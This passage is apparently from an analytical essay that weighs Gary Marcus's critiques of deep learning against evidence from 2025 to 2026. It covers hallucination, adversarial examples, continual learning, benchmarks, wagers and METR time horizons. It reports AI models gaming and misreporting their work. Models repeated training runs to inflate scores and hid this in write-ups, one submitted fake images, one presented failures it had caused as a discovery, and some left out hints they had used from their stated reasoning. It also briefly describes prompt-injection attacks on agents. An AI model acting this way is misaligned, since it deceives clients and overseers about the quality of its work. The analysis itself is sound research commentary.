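The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence for the tool claim. In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-open problems, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on Lean even more. Williams thinks its 17 million lines are probably more Lean than people have ever written. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language. Without Lean, other mathematicians would have had no practical way to check it.

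As Marcus argues, Lean probably also helped Claude find the proof, since it could catch mistakes along the way. But human mathematicians would also need a checker for 17 million lines. The need comes from the proof's length, so it is weak evidence of any special weakness in neural networks. Marcus also stresses the human guidance, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge's own account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

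### The dispute over who was vindicated

Marcus first claimed vindication in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton had compared hybrid systems to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and had said that progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replied that Code Interpreter was a case of putting programs inside, and quoted Chollet, who considers it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic.

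In April 2026, Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* made the same argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Marcus found that its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, many of them if-then rules like those of classical AI. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

The leaked file is weak evidence for that conclusion. Nearly all software contains if-then rules, including, as Marcus noted in 2020, the software that runs neural networks. Finding out what made Claude Code good would require testing the same software with a weaker model and the same model with simpler software, and Marcus did neither. A day later he singled out "version 4.6" for praise, which is the version number of the model, not the software around it.

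Some readers thought Marcus had conceded the argument. One commenter in the online discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* called his essay a surrender because he counted a language model with access to Python as a win for his side. That is a little unfair. As early as 2018, Marcus had called deep learning one tool among many and said researchers should keep it. He had always wanted to combine it with symbolic methods, an approach Hinton had dismissed.

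But a stronger objection is that the symbolic part is a tool the network has learned to use. AutoAscend's programmers wrote the rules for playing NetHack themselves, whereas with Code Interpreter, people supply a general-purpose programming language and the network decides what program to write. Hinton had objected to people putting the programs inside themselves. Marcus says that developers build this ability in rather than letting the model learn it. That is true of the connection to Python, but the model did learn how to write a suitable program. He concedes in the same essay that the code comes from a system that depends heavily on its training examples.

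Marcus is more cautious in his paper with Belle. In a footnote, they call it a "nuanced point of debate" whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a dedicated logic solver, without settling the question. They call neurosymbolic AI "likely necessary for progress" but not sufficient. In the 2025 essay, Marcus also doubted that adding code interpreters to language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, and wanted much closer integration. So most of the systems he cites as vindication are not the kind he thinks the field needs.

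Researchers remain divided. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority of respondents doubted that neural networks alone would match human intelligence, and most thought symbolic AI would have to play a large part. Sutton told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling said she would use anything that made her robots better.

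Studies of the networks give the implementation claim the most support. Lake and Baroni's small network, which had no symbolic parts, learned to attach new meanings to made-up words, which is a kind of binding. Othello-GPT recorded the contents of each square and used that record to choose legal moves. Nobody has shown that large language models do all their reasoning this way. In an exchange after his 2019 debate with Marcus, Yoshua Bengio had bet that deep learning could achieve symbol-like computation with its own methods. If he is right, networks need something like symbols but can learn it from data.

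## Limits the sceptics named that persisted

In 2018 Marcus named ten weaknesses of deep learning and proposed symbolic methods as part of the remedy. Networks have since overcome two of these weaknesses and reduced three. The other five persist, though most are now milder.

| Weakness named in 2018 | Verdict in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Persists | Trillions of words, against under 100 million for a child |
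| Learns shallowly, with little transfer | Reduced | Models learn unfamiliar games, but developers still train many skills separately |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Overcome | Models write very large programs, which are full of nested structure |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Overcome | Proofs of long-open problems; everyday questions that defeated GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| Is opaque | Persists | Researchers can trace only some decisions |
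| Doesn't use prior knowledge | Reduced | Models absorb it from text, but may not apply a known law |
| Confuses causation with correlation | Reduced | Good on familiar causes; in 2023, poor at inferring new ones |
| Presumes a stable world | Persists | Weights normally stay fixed after release |
| Gives answers nobody can fully trust | Persists | False statements, and inputs designed to fool the model |
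| Is hard to engineer with | Persists | No guarantees of behaviour in new conditions |

The verdict on prior knowledge is the most debatable. Marcus asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and whether to major in mathematics or neuroscience, and wrote that "no training set will tell us that". But chatbots trained on the web now give sensible advice on both. However, a developer who knows a law of physics still can't write it into a trained network and be sure the network will use it.

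### Why models make things up

A model hallucinates when it fluently states something that is false or has no basis in its sources. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explained hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a network could learn. They calculated that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

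Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai's team proposed deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering is then worth:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

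This is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI's figures from 2025 show how much this willingness to guess matters. On SimpleQA, a deliberately hard test of obscure facts, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right but declined 52%, so it was wrong only 26% of the time. Error rates are much lower in ordinary use. On typical ChatGPT requests, with web search available, 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for o3.

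By November 2026, some heavy users no longer saw false statements as the main problem. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, wrote that the remaining gaps were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He had asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works. Mollick checked it himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. But the model failed on taste, because its first version was accurate but joyless, its second was a children's game, and it detected neither problem. This is one user's impression, and he gives no error rates.

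Marcus expected unreliability to confine deep learning to uses where "stakes are low and perfect results optional", and in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024) he judged that this was still true. But models advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, which are neither low-stakes nor tolerant of mistakes, because a program can be run and a proof checked. They still made things up elsewhere.

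### The turtle taken for a rifle

One of Marcus's examples of an untrustworthy answer was a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. Anish Athalye and colleagues had made it in 2017 by calculating a surface pattern that would cause the network to misclassify the turtle from almost any angle. Researchers call an object or picture designed to cause such errors an adversarial example.

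The attacker uses the same gradients as in training, but changes the picture instead of the weights. Take a single unit that multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker raises every number with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε, and lowers every number with a negative weight by the same amount, the total rises by:

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A small colour picture, 224 pixels square, contains about 150,000 numbers, so changes too slight to see in each one can add up to a large total change.

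The best-known defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. This helps, but it takes a lot of compute. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record 74% accuracy on attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a simple test with ten categories, when the attacker could change each colour value by up to about 3%. Networks get nearly 100% of the unaltered pictures right. The team predicted that larger networks would level off at about 90% on attacked pictures. People also scored about 90%, because some attacks had changed what the picture seemed to show.

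Language models have a similar weakness, known as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. In a 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and more capable models were not much safer. Models have kept improving, but this has not solved the problem, so users still can't safely give an agent both their bank details and a stranger's email to read.

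### Why a released model stops learning

Marcus warned that deep learning suits stable worlds like Go better than changing ones. He gave the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu epidemics from searches but then missed the peak of the 2013 season. Tsimenidis (2020) wrote in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* that networks "must be trained anew" when the environment changes.

Developers still largely update models this way. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, because further training can damage abilities it already has. The same weights store many abilities, and gradient descent on new examples adjusts them to reduce error on those examples alone. It does nothing to protect the older abilities, so the network may lose them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

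Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps. Another remedy, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

total error = error on new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ measures its importance to the old tasks, and λ sets how strongly to protect it. With this method, one network learned ten Atari games in sequence, though not as well as ten separate networks would have.

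Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Continually resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline. For language models, a 2025 study from MIT found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on written examples, even when both teach the new task equally well. These results make continual learning more practical, but none has produced a model that improves at its job over months as an employee does.

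A model can keep notes instead. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by keeping its earlier reasoning, without changing its weights. The skill lasts only as long as the notes do, and the method doesn't always work. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced a test based on a complex board game and concluded that AI systems struggled to improve at the game through experience.

The companies have largely worked around this limit, at some expense, by training and releasing new models every few months, each with more recent knowledge than the last. These releases are much less useful to a customer who wants a model to learn the habits of one office.

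### How much text a model needs

A child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, so fewer than 100 million by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as a child hears by 13.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from that text, and a child also learns from sight, touch and people who respond. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, reduces the difference by limiting entrants to 100 million words. On its tests, which are mostly about grammar and understanding short texts, the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words. A network can therefore learn much of a language's structure from about as many words as a child encounters, but nobody has shown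 that it can learn to program or prove theorems from so few.

Marcus was right that neural networks need a lot of data, and the best-known systems trained on far more after he wrote. But this need held progress back only where data were scarce, and text was plentiful. Tsimenidis concluded in 2020 that in any uncharted territory "humans must go first", then train a model on what they had found. That is hard to reconcile with the new proofs that models found in 2026.

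### Explaining a network's decisions

Nobody can tell from a network's weights why it produces a given output, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have made progress by training a second network to represent the first one's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning.

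In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used this method to trace how a Claude model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first, then led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the Texas step was part of the calculation. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing.

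A reasoning model's written working is easier to read but can be misleading. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Marcus left open how much opacity would matter. He thought it might not matter if systems were robust and self-contained, but could be crucial when finding faults in larger ones. Developers have improved their networks without needing to understand them. Understanding matters more for the last of his ten complaints, that deep learning is hard to engineer with. He cited the researcher Léon Bottou's comparison with aircraft, whose designers build complex systems out of simpler ones with guaranteed performance. A network has no single faulty line of code to correct, so developers who find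 a fault usually train the network further and then test what else has changed.

AI companies release products with faults they have already documented. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol with a record score of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, points out that OpenAI wrote in its safety report that the model sometimes cheats.

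### Shelves, tents and housework

Marcus also proposed harder challenges for AI, including a robot that could build things "ranging from tents to IKEA shelves" by following instructions and handling the parts, without vast amounts of trial and error.

Three months later, researchers in Singapore announced that two robot arms had put together the frame of an IKEA chair in about twenty minutes, with more than half that time spent planning the movements. But people had programmed the order of the steps, so the robots weren't following the instructions. A 2025 system called Manual2Skill came much closer, using a language model that can interpret pictures to identify from the assembly manual which parts joined to which, and other programs to calculate the positions and movements. Its developers reported that it assembled several real pieces of IKEA furniture. That meets part of Marcus's challenge,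 though the system was built specially for furniture.

General models have begun to control robots too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's account of how robots run by Fable 5.2 solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for some of these tasks, so its success at them is the kind of transfer Marcus thought was missing.

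A housekeeper needs to do such things all day in a cluttered home without breaking anything. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have staff operate the machine remotely for chores the robot couldn't do. The need for data, a limit the sceptics had named, did hold robots back for years. Language models could learn from the text on the web, but there is no equivalent source for physical movements.

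### Paid projects from start to finish

Tests of single skills can miss weaknesses that ruin a whole piece of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained judges compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agree with one another more than 94% of the time. Of the projects, 230 are private so that developers can't train on them.

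| Date | System | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores come from Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Better models explain only part of the sixteenfold rise in just over a year. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the July agents worked in pairs. One did the project while the other played a demanding client, opened the files and sent back anything that was wrong. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of its rivals.

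AI systems still can't reliably identify the failures, so a client whose agent succeeds 41% of the time must pay someone to check which jobs succeeded. 新智元 reports that when AI systems replaced the human judges, they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, as many jobs do.

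Epoch AI tried the same kind of test on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the standards set for employees, so every task still needed correcting. Models did better at programming and data analysis than at work requiring judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard.

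### Inventing a training method

If models could do AI research by themselves, they might remove their own remaining weaknesses. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of this ability at Epoch AI. Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a new way to train a language model after pretraining, and gave them 3,000 GPU-hours each. The standard to match was a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

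On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its version made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after allowing for this and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and noted in their private reasoning that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its repeats at all.

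The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, though its output did not acknowledge this. The difficulty therefore lay in carrying out the idea as well as in coming up with it.

Owen and Bye nevertheless called recent progress "exceptionally fast". A model that can't do research alone can still help people do it faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task had a single number to improve, which suits models, so the gain may be smaller in research where nobody yet knows what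 to measure.

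## Were the claims about speed or about limits?

By September 2026, Marcus was complaining on X that people misremembered his 2022 essay or had never read it. He wrote that it was "neither about revenue or AI's potential upper limits". By his account, it had argued that making language models larger would not by itself lead to artificial general intelligence. Fast progress can't refute that claim, because it is about what general intelligence requires. His published work contains both this claim and the forecast his critics remember, that progress was about to stop.

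### What Marcus wrote in 2018 and 2022

One section of Marcus's 2018 paper is headed "Is deep learning approaching a wall?", and he answered that it "may well be". This is a claim about speed, since hitting a wall means progress stops, although he gave no date. He added that he had anticipated the wall in 2012. By his own account, the five years since had brought major advances in speech recognition, machine translation and board games.

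Most of the paper fits Marcus's later account better. The headings for nine of the ten weaknesses include the words "thus far", so they describe the field in 2018 rather than forecast its future. He thought deep learning was "not likely to disappear, nor should it". He also wrote that in a world with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique", which means the limit came from scarce data and was not fixed. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), published four days after the paper, already described the ten weaknesses as obstacles to artificial general intelligence, so Marcus did not invent that reading later.

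Speed is more prominent in the 2022 Nautilus essay. Its title, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", is in the present tense, and its subtitle is about what AI would need "to make real progress". Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", just before the phrase about diminishing returns. But he hedged both remarks, and most of the essay is about the history of symbolic AI and the case for hybrid systems.

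### What he later said he had meant

In March 2024, Marcus graded about twenty statements from the essay and marked none wrong. He acknowledged "immense progress", including GPT-4, but said this was "not really what the paper was about". He said it was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough, though he would have softened the title slightly. He did not grade the sentence about diminishing returns, which was the essay's clearest statement about speed.

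A month later, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus made the same point about speed without the "perhaps". He disputed that language models were improving exponentially and suggested that a plateau was near. That November, the investor Marc Andreessen said that buying more chips no longer made models more intelligent, and a journalist reported that OpenAI's gains were slowing. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus took this as proof that he had been right, and paraphrased Andreessen's remark as "deep learning is hitting a wall".

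By February 2025 Marcus was combining the two accounts. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he says that the essay's key claim was about pure scaling and general intelligence, and that he had been "agnostic" about how many more leaps there would be. He also credits the essay with "anticipating the slowing of pure LLMs". He admits that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work.

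Marcus gave both accounts in a single answer in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview that year in Communications of the ACM. He said that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI", and also that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in it. But his own 2018 paper had quoted Chollet using the phrase about deep learning.

### Moving goalposts or misquotation

Critics can make a good case from the timing of these accounts. In March 2024, when GPT-4's success was still recent, Marcus said that progress was not the point. In November, when progress seemed to slow, he treated the slowdown as confirmation. If slow progress supports a claim and fast progress can't count against it, the claim doesn't predict anything about speed. A Hacker News commenter, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces, accuses him of attaching obviously true statements, such as that language models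 make mistakes, to "unfalsifiable grand prognostications" of a crash.

Marcus also has a good case. On the first page of his 2018 paper, he says that researchers will need other techniques alongside deep learning to reach general intelligence. In another essay, for Nautilus, he called deep learning "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems" and invited readers to quote him. In a post that traeai reproduces, he insists that he said this "completely explicitly". Yet his best-known opponents disputed the headline. Fortune (2025) reprints LeCun's reply that AI was not hitting a wall, and Altman's joke about "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Neither remark addresses whether larger models would be enough, and within months LeCun published his own proposal for a different kind of learning machine.

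Critics who say Marcus forecast only a slowdown misrepresent him. But in both 2018 and 2022 he also suggested that a slowdown was close, and his other statements don't cancel those. A narrow version of his 2022 suggestion came partly true, since OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The broader version, that deep learning as a whole was running out of progress, was wrong.

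### Piekniewski and Thompson

Piekniewski's forecast was less ambiguous and could not reasonably be read as a claim about general intelligence. In *AI winter is well on its way*, he saw signs of "a huge decline in deep learning". Much of his evidence was about pace, including his impression that new papers were "evolutionary" where earlier ones had been "revolutionary". He did not know how deep the winter would be or what would follow it, but he expected it "sooner rather than later". Eight and a half years later, that timing has proved wrong, though a winter could still come.

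Thompson and colleagues' 2020 forecast about cost applied only if progress kept needing as much compute as before. Developers then found much more efficient methods, so later progress did not test the forecast. The condition also helped protect the forecast from being proved wrong, but the team stated it in advance. Marcus's critics would have had less to complain about if he had written in 2022 that he was agnostic about further leaps.

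### Two curves that look the same

A claim about limits says little about speed unless it includes a level and a date. Suppose that some measure of ability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but flattens as it approaches a ceiling K. A standard S-shaped curve for this is:

ability after t years = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))

The table compares a ceiling of 1,000 with one ten times higher.

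| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 |
| 14 | 943 | 6,210 |

After six years the curves differ by about 5%, which most tests of AI are too imprecise to detect. A sceptic who says in year 4 that there is a ceiling is right about both curves, but can't say whether growth will fade around year 8 or around year 12. An optimist who points to the steady doubling can't tell either, because the lower curve doubles almost as steadily at first. Each curve reaches half its ceiling after log₂(K − 1) years, which is 10.0 years for the lower and 13.3 for the higher, so a ceiling ten times higher delays the slowdown by only 3.3 doublings.

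Marcus and Altman had almost exactly this disagreement in late 2023. Altman told an audience in Cambridge that developers could keep climbing "the hill that we're on" and that its peak was "still pretty far away". He also said that building a system that could discover new physics would take another breakthrough. In a post, Marcus presented this as a conversion to his own view, but Altman had agreed only that there was a limit, not that it was near. A reader commented that Marcus's thesis "does not specify the distance to the wall". Marcus answered that the field had not made progress on the problems he had named.

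Some claims about limits also lacked a specific threshold. Marcus said in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021) that the toxicity problem in models like GPT-3 "is never going to be solved". He didn't say how rare toxic language would have to become to count as solved. In his 2024 review, he noted that toxic language was less common in ordinary use but still marked a related statement from the essay as true.

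### How a change of meaning protects a claim

In 2018 Marcus defined deep learning broadly, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns with multilayer neural networks. He noted that the outputs could represent words, so the definition covers language models. His 2022 title still referred to deep learning, but his argument about scaling concerned models like GPT-3. By November 2024 his target was "scaling", which he defined as adding data and compute without fundamental changes to the architecture. By February 2025 his target was the scaling of "pure LLMs", and he counted the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as new techniques.

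Whether R1's success counts against these claims depends on their wording. R1 is a many-layered network trained by gradient descent, so it is deep learning by the 2018 definition, and its success is evidence against the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. But its developers also used reinforcement learning, so its success supports the claim that pure scaling was not enough. Marcus also pointed to the rules that checked R1's answers in training as a neurosymbolic ingredient.

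If "scaling" means only making models larger, the claim that it has limits is almost impossible to refute. Developers nearly always change something besides size between one model and the next, and even GPT-4 was trained on human feedback. Someone defending the claim can therefore credit any success to the other changes and attribute any failure to scaling.

Optimists, by contrast, have broadened the meaning of "scaling". Marcus points out that people now also speak of a scaling law for the computation a model does while answering a question. If every method that uses more compute counts as scaling, the claim that scaling works can hardly be proved wrong either.

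### The wagers

Both sides of a bet have to agree on its wording in advance. Alexander's bet on image prompts settled the wording for one narrow ability, and Marcus has twice tried to do the same for general intelligence.

In the spring of 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Musk would win if AI passed at least three of five tests that Marcus had compiled with Davis. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on his website. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reported on 3 June that Musk had not answered.

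Four of the five tests reappeared in a bet that someone accepted. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20/22). A panel of judges will decide the outcome, and each task may use only around $1 million of compute and ten weeks of one person's work.

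The judges have not ruled on anything yet. The table sets the tasks beside the nearest evidence from late 2026.

| Task | Wager | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Both | In 2025 Marcus thought models got this right only some of the time |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Both | Good work on famous books, which are much easier because critics have written about them |
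| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Both | Models often finish very large programs if the results are easy to check, but "bug-free" is stricter |
| Convert published proofs into a formal language | Both | The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, but the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20 |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Musk | Household robots were still expected to need remote operators for some chores in 2025 |
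| Master almost any new video game within hours | Brundage | GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are small |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery almost unaided | Brundage | Proofs of long-open problems, many from a single prompt |
| Write biographies, and legal briefs, without inventing anything (two tasks) | Brundage | Models make false statements less often but have not stopped |
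| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, and Oscar-calibre screenplays (two tasks) | Brundage | Fable 5.2 showed poor taste in one user's test |

The code, proof and game tasks look closest to being met, and the judges could reasonably accept the mathematical results as the discovery. But Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two tasks, and it could fail both the prize-calibre books and the screenplays. A single invented court case would then be the third failure.

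The bet is therefore a poor test of how fast AI is improving. Metaculus forecasters expected rapid progress but still thought Marcus would win. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. The site's forecasters also gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

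Matthew and Tamay, two researchers who expected slower progress, bet money on a list of milestones that are easier to check. The list included over 80% accuracy on a set of competition programming problems and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any. They would win if no more than one milestone was reached by the end of 2025. The Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chances at 8% in February 2025.

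Marcus has also made some forecasts with deadlines. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025), he said that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of that year, and that he wouldn't be shocked if the number were zero. Unlike his essays, this forecast specifies both a level of performance and a date.

### A scored record

A user called davegoldblatt tried to grade everything Marcus had said on his Substack newsletter. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* describes 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts, which Claude and ChatGPT scored against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked. He did best on specific technical criticisms, and commenters on Hacker News noted that he did badly on predictions of a financial crash.

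The scores are weak evidence. No person checked the verdicts, and davegoldblatt conceded that using language models to judge claims about language models was circular. Each claim also counts separately, so a writer who correctly says ninety times that models make things up and wrongly says ten times that progress is ending scores 90%. One commenter suggested linking the claims, so that a true statement would earn less credit when the writer had used it to support a false one.

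The collection also begins in May 2022, two months after the Nautilus essay, so it leaves out both texts that people are arguing about.

### How fast progress has been

The best-known measure of speed is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

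chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

The early figures below come from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The November 2026 figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new and harder tasks.

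| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| o3 (2025) | About 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Best public models (November 2026) | Up to 27 hours |

From GPT-2 to late 2026, the horizon grew about 49,000-fold. It doubled between 15 and 16 times in under eight years, or every six months on average, though the change of tasks makes this a rough figure. Progress also sped up. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Kinniment and colleagues found that it doubled about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. If deep learning had been running into a wall in 2022, the doubling time should have lengthened.

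Other measures give broadly similar results. Orban (2025) quotes a METR analysis of nine other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, video understanding and driving, with a median doubling time of about four months and a range of 2.5 to 17 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

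### What a time horizon leaves out

A model that fails half the time is of limited use for work that nobody checks. If b is 1 in the formula above, the horizon for 80% success is a quarter of the horizon for 50% success, so 27 hours becomes less than seven. Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the 80% horizons have also grown exponentially, so the choice of threshold affects the level much more than the trend.

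The tasks also favour work that a program can grade. Software maintainers reviewed code that had passed another benchmark's automatic tests and rejected about half of it for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. METR's November update added tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer than most programming tasks to the open-ended abilities Marcus had in mind.

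Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. In the analysis of nine benchmarks, they were an hour or more for many reasoning and coding tests but about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen, possibly because the models had poor tools.

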